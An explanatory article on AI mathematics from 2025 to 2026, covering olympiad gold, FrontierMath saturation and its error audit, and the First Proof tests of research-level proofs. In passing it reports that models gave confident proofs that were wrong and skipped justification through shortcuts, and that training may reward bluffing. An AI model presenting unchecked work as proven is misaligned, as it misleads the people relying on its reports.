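# From olympiad gold to research mathematics: what AI achieved in 2025 and 2026

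## What did olympiad gold in 2025 show, and how does research differ from a contest?

In July 2025 two artificial intelligence (AI) systems, one from OpenAI and one from Google DeepMind, reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students. Both were large language models, programs that learn to continue text from enormous amounts of writing and are then trained further to work through problems. Mathematicians disagreed about what the score meant. Some expected AI to move on to research soon, while others pointed out that a school contest contains only questions somebody has already answered. By the end of November 2026 AI had proved major theorems, including the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

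### The 2025 results

Each country sends up to six students to the IMO, all under 20 and not yet at university. Over two days they attempt six problems in algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement). A complete solution earns seven points, so the maximum is 42. In 2025, according to the IMO's *Results*, 630 contestants from 110 countries took part, and the 72 who won gold needed at least 35 points.

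OpenAI's experimental model and an advanced version of DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think each scored exactly 35, solving five of the six problems. Both read the problems in ordinary language and wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose within the contest's time limits. Former IMO medalists marked OpenAI's solutions (Liu 2026, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*). DeepMind submitted its solutions to the IMO's own graders, known as coordinators, who applied the same criteria as for students, according to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart 2025). Evan Chen, who coaches the US team and served as a coordinator that year, explains in *IMO 2024 and 2025* (published under his blog name, vEnhance, 2025) that before the exam the organizers fix a marking scheme for each problem, which sets out how many points the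 usual kinds of partial progress earn.

The coordinators certified only the solutions. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, as saying that the organization could not validate the methods, the amount of computing used, whether humans had helped or whether the results could be reproduced. DeepMind disclosed some of its preparation. Luong and Lockhart write that the team trained the model on extra theorem-proving data and gave it a curated collection of good solutions and general hints for IMO problems. The model also explored several lines of attack in parallel before answering. Emily Riehl, the mathematician who wrote the Scientific American article, objected to comparing students with systems that generate many solutions and submit the best. Students who worked separately and then pooled their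 efforts would probably also score higher than they would alone.

The 2025 result was a large improvement on 2024, when DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 scored 28 points, a silver-medal result. In 2024, experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages, and the computation took two to three days. The 2025 gold-medal systems needed no such translation and finished within the 4.5-hour sessions.

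It is less clear whether the score revealed any new mathematical ability. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that it did not, using Chen's difficulty ratings. The IMO normally has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025 the five problems that both systems solved were rated between 5 and 25, and problem 6, which both missed, was rated 50. Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 from the US national contest, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The 2025 contest therefore had no problems rated between 25 and 50, where results would have been informative. The models' reliability did impress Epoch AI, because each had a single submission and produced five proofs without a logical gap. A year later, AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026) reported full marks on the 2026 problems for models from two Chinese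 companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu.

### Answers, proofs and machine checks

Problem 6 also shows the difference between an answer and a proof. Contestants had to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 by 2025 grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. A simple arrangement uses 4,048 tiles, but the minimum is 2,112. Epoch AI infers from the lack of partial credit that none of the AI systems found this number. A contestant who wrote only "2,112" would have earned very little, because a solution must give an arrangement with that many tiles and prove that no arrangement uses fewer. A proof is a chain of reasoning in which every step follows from earlier steps or established facts. Many tests of AI require only the final answer. These questions are easy to grade because a program can compare the response with a stored answer,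 but nobody reads the reasoning, so a lucky guess counts as much as a sound argument.

A conjecture is a statement that has been proposed as true but not yet proved. Supporting examples alone cannot prove it. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. That one counterexample disproves the conjecture that the formula always gives a prime. In *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, Chen and Jiang (2026) describe proving a conjecture as a search for a path of valid steps from known facts to the statement, and refuting it as a search for one counterexample in a huge set of candidates.

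An open problem is a question with no known solution. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left behind an unusual number of them. The website erdosproblems.com lists more than 1,100 questions that he posed or promoted. They vary widely in difficulty, and specialists have failed for decades to solve some of them, while others have had almost no attention. On that site, "open" means only that the maintainer knows of no solution.

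Long proofs are hard to check, and expert readers miss errors. Lean is a programming language that lets a computer do the checking. Here is a complete Lean proof that the sum of two odd whole numbers is even:

```lean
theorem odd_add_odd (a b : ℤ)
    (ha : ∃ m : ℤ, a = 2*m + 1) (hb : ∃ n : ℤ, b = 2*n + 1) :
    ∃ k : ℤ, a + b = 2*k := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n + 1, by rw [hm, hn]; ring⟩
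```

The first three lines state the theorem that if a and b are each twice some number plus one, then a + b is twice some number k. The next two lines introduce m and n, with a = 2m + 1 and b = 2n + 1. The last line gives m + n + 1 as the value of k and has Lean confirm by algebra that (2m + 1) + (2n + 1) equals 2(m + n + 1). If the last line gave m + n instead, the two sides would differ by 2 and Lean would reject the proof.

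Lean's kernel is a small program that makes the final check of a proof by applying fixed logical rules, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof. A reader who trusts the kernel still has to check that the formal statement means what the author intended, which takes a few seconds for the example above but can be a serious task for a theorem about fluid flow.

### How research differs

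Liu, a mathematician at Stanford, thinks the old comparison of mathematics with chess suits contests reasonably well, because the syllabus is fixed, every problem has a solution, and there is a large archive of past problems to train on. Research has none of these features. A conjecture may be false, or existing methods may not be enough to prove it. The standard axioms may not even decide the question. They neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, for example, which is a statement about the sizes of infinite sets. Olympiad contestants also know, as researchers do not, that a fairly short proof exists using school-level tools, so they can drop any approach that seems to need more.

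Research can also take much longer than a contest. Riehl, who once sat a nine-hour selection exam for the US team, remarks that a problem at the frontier can take nine years. Liu notes that proofs can run to hundreds of pages and that a single wrong lemma (an intermediate result) wastes all the work built on it. There may be no sign of the error. An IMO coordinator can use a marking scheme to see what each partial step is worth, but a researcher with half an argument often cannot tell whether it will lead to a proof or a dead end. An olympiad problem can usually be solved with a variant of a method that solved an earlier one, whereas a research problem may need an idea nobody has had.

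The research literature is worse training data than an archive of contest solutions. Published papers contain errors, and they record the finished proof without the failed attempts or the intuition that led to it. Training data also cannot contain results nobody has found. Riehl gives an example of what may happen near the limits of that data. Every model that Riehl asked in 2025 assumed that a certain fact about ordinary categories, structures that mathematicians use to organize other structures, also holds for their infinite-dimensional relatives. Specialists know that it does not, but the models extended the textbook pattern too far, in fluent and plausible prose.

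Contests are harsher than research in one respect. Agarwal and Gaule (2020) point out in *Invisible Geniuses* that contestants work without books or help from colleagues, both of which researchers use constantly. Research also varies by field. Liu describes combinatorics as relying on technique, the Langlands program (a vast set of conjectures linking number theory with other fields) on theory, and low-dimensional topology on geometric intuition that is sometimes hard to write down. Olympiad problems come mostly from technique-heavy fields, and it is unclear whether skill in one kind of field carries over to another, for people or for models.

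Solving is also only one stage of the work. Liu describes research as a loop of six:

- Discovery: noticing a pattern and proposing a conjecture that would explain it.
- Problem solving: proving or disproving the conjecture, or computing an answer.
- Verification: checking that the solution is correct.
- Understanding: working out why the proof succeeds, which idea in it is new, and how it connects to other results.
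- Communication: papers, talks and teaching.
- Application: using the result on other problems, inside mathematics or outside it.

At the IMO, a committee chooses the questions before the students arrive, and coordinators verify the solutions afterward. Contestants only have to solve the problems and explain their solutions well enough to satisfy a grader. Lean can do much of the verification. Mathematicians still argue about how far AI can find worthwhile questions or supply understanding, and a gold medal is almost no evidence on either.

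### What olympiad scores predict in people

Given all these differences, one might expect olympiad scores to say little about research. In people they say quite a lot. Agarwal and Gaule collected the records of all 4,710 people who competed at the IMO between 1981 and 2000 and followed their mathematical careers up to 2015. They then compared contestants from the same country and the same year. Each additional point out of 42 went with the following differences:

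| Later outcome | Difference per extra IMO point |
|---|---|
| Doctorate in mathematics | +1 percentage point |
| Mathematical publications | +2.6% |
| Citations | +4.3% |
| Invited speaker at the International Congress of Mathematicians | +0.1 percentage points |
| Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics | +0.03 percentage points |

Only about 0.2 percent of the contestants ever won a Fields Medal, so the last figure, though small, means that ten extra points are associated with a difference larger than the average chance. The study also found that an IMO gold medalist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as someone with a doctorate from one of the ten top-ranked mathematics departments. The exact multiple deserves little weight because only about nine of the 4,710 contestants won the medal, but the direction seems secure. The IMO (2026) announced that two of the four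 2026 Fields medalists, Yu Deng and Jacob Tsimerman, had won olympiad gold.

Agarwal and Gaule compared contestants who had just made a medal threshold with those who had just missed it and found no sign that the medal itself had a further effect on careers, though the estimates are imprecise. This suggests that the score reflects ability the student already has, through talent, practice or both. Points on problems 3 and 6, normally the hardest, predicted later success more strongly than points on the other four. For winning a Fields Medal, the difference per point was more than three times as large on those two problems. The AI systems of 2025 earned nothing on problem 6, and problem 3 was easy by its usual standard, so almost all of their 35 points came from the kind of problem that is less predictive of a person's later success.

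A high score did not guarantee a research career. Only 22 percent of the contestants went on to a doctorate in mathematics. Those from low-income countries produced 34 percent fewer publications and received 56 percent fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same score. This suggests that a career also depends on teachers, money, a good department and years of reading. Kevin Buzzard, now a professor at Imperial College London, recalled that when he arrived at Cambridge as an undergraduate with an IMO gold medal, he was "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there."

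There are good reasons not to assume the correlation holds for machines. A teenager's high score is evidence of a general ability that goes on to develop, because people who are good at contest problems tend to have other mathematical skills too. A model's skills can come in other combinations. Johannes Schmitt, a mathematician in Zurich, said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* that virtually no trained person would make so many basic errors while also producing subtle, original and correct ideas. The models also showed an unusual mix of skills at the IMO. Problem 1, the easiest for people, can be solved with one geometric observation about lines covering a triangle of dots. The models needed paragraphs of algebra to establish the same point, which Epoch AI thinks is probably because they lack spatial intuition.

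A model trained extensively on contest problems may be weaker at research than its score suggests. It may also be stronger, because it has absorbed a great deal of the research literature. A new undergraduate has read almost none of it, which was the young Buzzard's main handicap. Igor Pak of the University of California, Los Angeles, told Quanta Magazine that ChatGPT was "fantastic in finding the right references." We cannot tell from the human data which effect is larger.

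### Gold and the human range

The human range in a field is the span of ability from a beginner to the best living expert, and traversal is AI's passage from one end to the other. The idea comes from debates about how quickly AI would overtake people once it had reached an ordinary human level. *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015) found that computers crossed the range gradually in games, beating slightly better players year after year. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) estimates that the traversal took about 49 years, from a program of roughly beginner strength in 1957 to one rated higher than any human player in 2006. The starting date is rough because the ratings for the early programs come from a graph without sources. Go took more than 30 years, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (AI Impacts,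 2020).

The opposing view is that people differ very little in intelligence on any scale wide enough to include mice and possible machines. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* attributes this view to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Some who accept it conclude that the gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein only seems large to us, and that AI will cross it quickly.

Mathematics has no equivalent of a chess rating, so it is hard to say how far olympiad gold is, in ability or in time, from the level of the best living mathematicians. A gold medalist is already close to the top of everyone who has ever studied mathematics, but is only beginning compared with working mathematicians. Quanta Magazine likened the 2025 results to AI entering an ambitious college mathematics program. Most research careers start with a doctorate, and among the contestants in Agarwal and Gaule's study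 who earned one in mathematics, nine in ten had it within 13 years of their last olympiad. If AI advanced through the human range in mathematics at the pace it did in chess, it could take decades to get from gold to the level of the best mathematicians. It might take only a year or two if that range is narrow.

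## Did high scores on FrontierMath show research ability?

FrontierMath is a collection of several hundred mathematics problems that range from olympiad difficulty to small pieces of research. The research group Epoch AI built it with more than 60 mathematicians and launched it on November 7, 2024. The leading models at the time solved fewer than 2 percent of the problems, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra had solved 97.6 percent of the hardest problems. These are much closer to research than anything at the IMO, but each has an answer that its author already knew and that a program can check.

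### How the test works

Epoch AI keeps nearly all the problems private. This guards against contamination, where a problem's solution, or something close to it, appears in a model's training data or search results.

FrontierMath has four tiers. 量子位 compares Tier 1 to hard undergraduate and olympiad problems, except that solvers may use more advanced tools. Tier 2 is at the level of a late-stage graduate student, and Tier 3 resembles the exploratory questions students meet early in a doctorate. Epoch AI added Tier 4 in July 2025, the same month as the olympiad results. Most of the people who wrote its problems are professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each spent a few weeks on a small project in their own specialty and turned the result into one question with a checkable answer.

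Under the rules in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model may reason at length and run Python programs. It answers by submitting a Python function that returns a number or some other mathematical object, and it scores one point if the object is correct and nothing otherwise. It also scores nothing if it uses up a million tokens (the fragments of words in which models read and write) before answering. The instructions call for an explanation, but it earns no points.

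### A sample problem

In one problem that Epoch AI has made public, the solver must find a polynomial p of degree 19 and calculate p(19). For any polynomial, the set of points (x, y) at which p(x) = p(y) includes the line x = y, and for most polynomials the other points form one curve that does not break up any further. Here the whole set must break into at least three pieces, not all of them straight lines. The polynomial must also have real coefficients and only odd powers of x, begin with x¹⁹ and end with −19x.

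A smaller case shows how such a set can break up. If p(x) = x³ − 3x, then

p(x) − p(y) = (x − y)(x² + xy + y² − 3),

so the set consists of a line and an ellipse. Many mathematicians would recognize x³ − 3x as a member of a famous family, the Chebyshev polynomials. With a suitable scaling, the member of degree n turns t + 1/t into tⁿ + 1/tⁿ. For degree 19, write x as t + 1/t and y as s + 1/s. Then p(x) = p(y) exactly when s¹⁹ equals t¹⁹ or 1/t¹⁹, which means that s is t or 1/t multiplied by one of the nineteen complex numbers whose 19th power is 1. The number 1 itself gives the line x = y. The other eighteen pair off and give nine ellipses. That makes ten pieces, and the polynomial does end in −19x.

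Computing p(19) is then easy, because each member of the family follows from the two before it. This function would earn the point:

```python
def answer():
    a, b = 2, 19
    for _ in range(18):
        a, b = b, 19*b - a
    return b
```

The function returns 1,876,572,071,974,094,803,391,179. Epoch AI chose answers of this kind because nobody could guess a 25-digit number by luck. But the function contains no proof that the Chebyshev polynomial is the only one that meets the conditions. If another polynomial also met them, p(19) might have a second value and the question would have no single answer. Ruling that out is the hard part of the mathematics, and it takes a theorem about the symmetries of polynomials of prime degree. A model can skip this proof by assuming that the first polynomial that fits is the right one, since the question asks for one number. In research, nobody guarantees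 in advance that a problem has a single answer.

Models have taken shortcuts of this sort on the private problems too. When Tier 4 appeared, models had solved three of its problems in total, and according to 量子位 those solutions relied on correct assumptions that the models had not properly justified. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that Jay Pantone, who works on counting problems at Marquette University, judged two later solutions to his problems valid but noted that both used numerical shortcuts he had not intended. The number theorist Ken Ono was generally favorable about a solution to his problem but found its written explanation not rigorous enough.

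Skipping the proof can also lead a model to a wrong answer. Another author told Epoch AI that models got his problem wrong because they made a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. He had to try to prove it when he met the problem in his own research, and he found that the truth was more subtle. A well-chosen final-answer question can therefore test some of the care that a proof requires, but only when the obvious guess is false.

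### From 2 percent to saturation

In July 2025, the best score on Tier 4 was only about 5 percent. In October, GPT-5 Pro set a record by solving 6 of the 48 private problems, one more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. A second run of GPT-5 Pro also solved six, and the two runs solved eight different problems between them. On a test this small, a one-problem lead is little evidence that GPT-5 Pro was better than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

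That month Epoch AI also asked how many of the easier problems any model could solve. On a single run, the best model solved 29 percent of the private problems in Tiers 1 to 3. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) pooled every run on record and found that some model had solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57 percent, at least once. The author, Greg Burnham, ran GPT-5 on the whole set 32 times to find out whether repeated attempts would close the gap. The share of problems it had solved at least once rose from 29 percent after one run to 46 percent after 32, and each doubling of the runs added less than the last. Burnham then drew ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, but it solved none of them.

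Later models did much better. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 Tier 4 problems in January 2026. That spring GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38 percent on Tier 4 and 50 percent on Tiers 1 to 3, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In June, after Epoch AI had revised the problems, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88 percent on Tier 4 and 87 percent on Tiers 1 to 3, according to Epoch AI figures reported in The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The September figure for Astra comes from OpenAI's own launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

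| Date | Model | Version of the test | Tier 4 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 1 | 6 of 48 (13%) |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 1 | 15 of 48 (31%) |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 1 | 18 of 48 (38%) |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 2 | about 75% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 36 of 41 (88%) |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 40 of 41 (98%) |

Epoch AI ran the tests in every row but the last. OpenAI tested Astra itself and published the best score from any effort setting, so that figure may be slightly inflated. 量子位 gives Fable 5 a score of 90.2 percent, which amounts to one more solved problem than in the table.

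Astra also solved the one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved. It was one of Pantone's, and this time he found the solution quite close to his own. Each problem in the tier had now been solved by at least one model, and Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to separate the best models. Epoch AI had once warned on its website that AI might not solve some of these problems for decades.

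### The error audit

The test changed between the spring and June scores. OpenAI had noticed more mistakes in the problems than it expected, and Epoch AI began an independent audit. According to 量子位, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 first flagged suspicious problems, and mathematicians then checked them one at a time. On June 12, 2026, Epoch AI released a second version that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. It corrected 135 and removed 12, which left 338 of the original 350, with 295 in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 in Tier 4. Two of the Tier 4 problems are public, so models are now tested on the other 41.

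Epoch AI had badly underestimated the errors. At launch it estimated that 7 percent of problems had errors, and in October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2 percent. Some errors were in the wording, and others were in the answers or the grading program. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a misworded public problem that several models had answered correctly as written. In January 2026 Epoch AI also found that GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 had each lost a point because of a grading error.

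In October 2025, Burnham concluded that about 20 percent of the problems were beyond the models of the day, after allowing for errors in 10 percent. The audit weakens that conclusion because it found that more than 40 percent needed correction or removal. Some of the problems that GPT-5 failed on every attempt may have had incorrect reference answers.

The revision also makes it unclear how much of the jump from 38 to 88 percent on Tier 4 came from better problems and how much from better models. One model's score on both versions would be the most direct evidence, but the published counts already set a limit. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of 48 problems on the first version. The revision removed seven Tier 4 problems and corrected twelve. It would have helped GPT-5.4 Pro most if the model had failed all nineteen and would have solved the twelve once they were corrected. Its score would then have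 been 30 out of 41, or 73 percent.

GPT-5.5 scored about 75 percent on the new version, so corrections could explain almost all of its apparent lead over GPT-5.4 Pro. Fable 5 and Astra solved more of the same corrected problems than GPT-5.5 did, so corrections cannot explain the later gains.

A similar calculation gives a minimum for real progress. By the spring of 2026, models had solved 20 of the 48 private problems in at least one run and had never solved the other 28. Even if every problem that Epoch AI removed or corrected was among those 28, nine unaltered problems remain. AI had solved all nine by September, which is more than a fifth of the tier.

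Changes in the test's rules explain little of the rise in scores. Version 2 has the same token limit and Python tools as the final form of version 1. Epoch AI raised the limit tenfold in November 2025, after GPT-5 Pro's record, but when Burnham gave GPT-5 the higher limit on Tiers 1 to 3, its score rose only from 25 to 29 percent. Some runs used a different harness, the software around a model that gives it tools and manages its work. Epoch AI tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website because the standard harness kept timing out. When it tested GPT-5 Pro both ways, the model solved six problems each time. The June scores for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 came from the standard harness.

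### OpenAI's access to the problems

OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, and its models are among those Epoch AI tests on it. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only in December 2024, the month after the launch, and was criticized for the delay. The arrangement also gave OpenAI access to problems and solutions that no other AI company has. On the first version, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI could see all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237 of them, as well as 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems with their solutions. Epoch AI withheld the other 20 Tier 4 problems.

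A model that had trained on the problems OpenAI could see should do better on those than on the ones held out. OpenAI's models did the reverse on Tier 4:

| Model | Problems OpenAI could see | Held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, two runs together | 3 of 28 | 5 of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 5 of 28 | 10 of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 7 of 28 | 11 of 20 |

The held-out problems may be easier, which could hide a small benefit from access. On Tiers 1 to 3, by contrast, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, solving 52 percent of them and 42 percent of the rest. Epoch AI found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences statistically significant.

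Claude Fable 5 is better evidence that a model could get most of the way to saturation without whatever OpenAI gained from its arrangement. The model scored 88 percent on Tier 4, and its developer, Anthropic, competes with OpenAI and has no access to the private set.

### Research skill or command of known methods

Some mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath problems, including the number theorist Dan Romik, were impressed by what the models did. After GPT-5.2 Pro solved a problem by Joel Hass, who studies low-dimensional topology and geometry, he suggested a harder version, and the model solved that too. If it had found its first answer through a lucky numerical pattern, it would probably have failed on the second. Epoch AI estimates that a typical problem would take several hours for a researcher who already works in the relevant branch, and that Tier 4 problems can take experts weeks. No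 mathematician specializes in all the branches that FrontierMath covers, so the best models of autumn 2026 have a wider range at this kind of work than any one person.

But as at the IMO, people had chosen the questions for the models. Each question's author had found that existing methods could settle it within weeks, and had made the answer a single object that a program can check. That format excludes most of what mathematicians publish. A typical theorem states that something holds in every case, so the only possible final answer is "true," which a model could guess half the time.

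Knowledge of the literature also seems to account for part of the scores. In the October 2025 data, Epoch AI found that 14 of the solved problems had been solved only by ChatGPT Agent, the one system in the main comparison that could search the web. Burnham thought this unsurprising, because some problems call for adapting an obscure result. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint. Researchers also use existing results whenever they can, but finding a result is a different ability from coming up with the idea behind it.

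Models did far worse on questions that nobody had answered. GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of the unsolved problems in a separate Epoch AI collection. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra solved only 2 of 68 open Erdős problems in the standard run. The Erdős comparison is a little unfair, because that test requires a complete proof in Lean on a fixed budget. Even so, scores of 98 percent on Tier 4 and 3 percent on open problems do not show that the two kinds of problem require the same ability.

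The scores show that in about fourteen months AI went from answering almost none to nearly all of the benchmark's questions, which take specialists days or weeks. This suggests that olympiad gold reflected more than a knack for school mathematics. The scores are weaker evidence that AI can have original ideas, because a high score is possible without them, and hardly any evidence that it can write proofs.

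A harder set of final-answer questions would probably not help for long. In a May 2026 article that Epoch AI's *AI in math* summarizes, Burnham argues that new reasoning tests must do without at least one of four conveniences: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading, and a level at which human experts still beat the models. A test that asks for proofs is harder to grade, because experts have to read every solution unless the model writes its argument in Lean.

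## Could AI prove results that mathematicians had found but not yet published?

First Proof is a series of tests in which AI systems try to write complete proofs of small research results. Eleven mathematicians launched it in February 2026. Each question comes from the work of a mathematician who has already proved the result but has not put the proof online or presented it in public, so a model cannot look it up. The mathematician can also say how long the proof took to find. In the organizers' trials in February, public models solved two of the first ten questions. In October, the best system solved nine of ten new questions.

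### The first ten questions

Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, took their questions from fields ranging from algebraic topology to numerical linear algebra. Most were lemmas from larger works, with proofs of roughly five pages or less. Howlett (2026), in *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, compares them to problems a mathematician might give a talented graduate student. The team posted the questions with encrypted answers on February 5, and released the answers just after the deadline on February 13. In between, anyone could try any AI system on the questions, with full web access.

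The proofs were not completely secret. A proof nearly identical to the one for question 9 already existed. An archived copy of Martin Hairer's website contained a sketch of the proof for question 1, but the models failed to fill in its gaps.

The organizers gave public models, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, one attempt at each question. According to Howlett, the models produced a confident proof every time, but only the proofs for questions 9 and 10 were correct. The companies did better with systems they had not released. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) lists five proofs by an internal model as probably correct, for questions 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10. OpenAI at first believed a sixth proof, for question 2, but withdrew it after mathematicians examined it. Google DeepMind entered Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini Deep Think. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof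 autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report that most of the experts they consulted judged its proofs correct on six questions: 2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The experts disagreed only on question 8, where five of seven accepted the proof. Together, the two companies' lists cover every question except 1 and 3.

These counts come from the companies, because the organizers did not grade anything in the first round. The organizers also could not tell how much people had helped. One of them, Lauren Williams, asked Howlett, "how do we judge how much is human and how much is AI?" OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked promising. They also asked it to expand parts of some proofs after experts had commented, and for some questions they picked the best of several attempts. The rules barred human mathematical input, but it is hard to decide what counts.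 Even a request to clarify one step, which contains no mathematics, takes an expert to know which step is weak.

DeepMind's team pasted the questions into Aletheia unchanged, did not edit the proofs, and e-mailed them to the organizers 52 minutes before the deadline. But the team ran two versions of Aletheia and chose the better proof for each question, which also takes expertise. On their own, one version solved four questions and the other solved five.

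### How Aletheia checks its proofs

Aletheia, which DeepMind had also run on 700 open Erdős problems, consists of a Generator, a Verifier and a Reviser (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, 2026). The Generator writes a candidate solution in ordinary mathematical prose, and the Verifier checks it for errors. If the Verifier finds any, the Reviser rewrites the solution and the Verifier checks it again. The loop ends when the Verifier approves a solution. If it hasn't approved one within a preset number of attempts, Aletheia reports failure.

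All three parts use the same underlying model, but one can still catch another's mistakes. DeepMind found that a model often detects flaws it missed while writing a solution if it is given the finished solution without the long reasoning that produced it. Feng and colleagues suggest this may be because training rewards a model for bluffing when it has no answer, or because the earlier reasoning makes a wrong conclusion look better supported than it is.

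The benefit is mostly reliability. On DeepMind's private set of doctoral-level exercises, Aletheia answered fewer than 60 percent of the questions but got more than 82 percent of those right. On First Proof, it offered no proof for questions 1, 3, 4 and 6, whereas the public models had offered one for every question.

The Verifier can still miss errors. One version of Aletheia based its proof for question 7, in topology, on the Euler characteristic of a shape, which for a solid like a cube is the number of corners minus edges plus faces. If a finite shape has a symmetry that swaps all its pieces in pairs, this number must be even. Aletheia applied this rule without establishing the finiteness condition it needs, so the proof failed. The other version solved the question, but used about ten times as much computing as DeepMind had seen Aletheia need before. Question 7 was unusually hard. Shmuel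 Weinberger had listed it as an open problem in a 2023 book before solving it with two colleagues.

### The second round

Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe the second round in *First Proof Second Batch*. The organizers ran every test themselves. Outside mathematicians contributed ten new problems with proofs of at most eight pages, and each wrote in advance what was new in the proof and how long it had taken. In April, before the test, the contributors tried their problems on several public models with a 30-minute limit, and the models solved none of the final ten.

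Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to work on them without human contact. It could use only public models, a rule that excluded Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, as Castelvecchi (2026) notes in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*. OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt per problem. Three university teams entered harnesses that called such models many times.

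Thirty referees graded the 39 submissions, mostly at a two-day meeting at Harvard in June. Each submission was identified by a random animal name instead of its system's name, and two or three specialists read it. They rated it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. An error counted as minor only if the referee was confident that a mathematician in the field could fix it and that nobody would need to check the fix. A correct proof received at least "minor revisions," however bad its writing or citations. The organizers combined the reports into one decision per submission, and the top two ratings counted as a pass.

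| System | Flawless | Minor | Major | Rejected | Passes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems received at least one pass. ProofCouncil has only nine submissions because errors in OpenAI's service stopped it from answering problem 6. The organizers thought ProofCouncil would plausibly have passed that problem, since ChatGPT did. Momus ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and technical faults spoiled some of its work. The cost given for Momus is an estimate from list prices.

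The two leading harnesses used GPT-5.5 Pro as their main model, so comparing them with ChatGPT alone shows roughly what the harnesses added. UCLA's passed the same five problems as ChatGPT alone, at 41 times the cost. ProofCouncil gained problems 3 and 5, at 27 times the cost. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop much like Aletheia's, in which one copy of the model writes and another criticizes. The writer can also consult a "council" of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A new critic with no memory of earlier drafts has to approve the final proof. On problem 10, the original critic accepted drafts in seven rounds, and the new critic correctly rejected every one. But a critic approved a bad proof of problem 8, and the critics never accepted the proof of problem 3, which the referees passed.

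### Two attempts at one problem

Problem 3, from Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, is the easiest of the ten to state. Take any number of coins, each of which lands heads with probability p, and give them weights that add up to 1. On average, the coins that land heads weigh p in total. For which values of p is their total weight at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights?

It fails for p between 1/3 and 1/2. With three coins of weight 1/3, at least two must land heads for the total to reach p. This happens with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is less than p. At p = 0.4, for example, it is 0.352. It also fails for p between 1/2 and 1, because two coins of equal weight must both land heads, and the probability of that is p², which is less than p.

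ProofCouncil's main tool for the positive cases was a coloring argument. For p = 1/k, each coin gets one of k colors at random. The weights of the colors add up to 1, so at least one color weighs 1/k or more. The colors are interchangeable, so red has at least a 1/k chance of weighing that much. Each coin is red with probability 1/k, the same as its probability of heads, so the claim also holds for heads.

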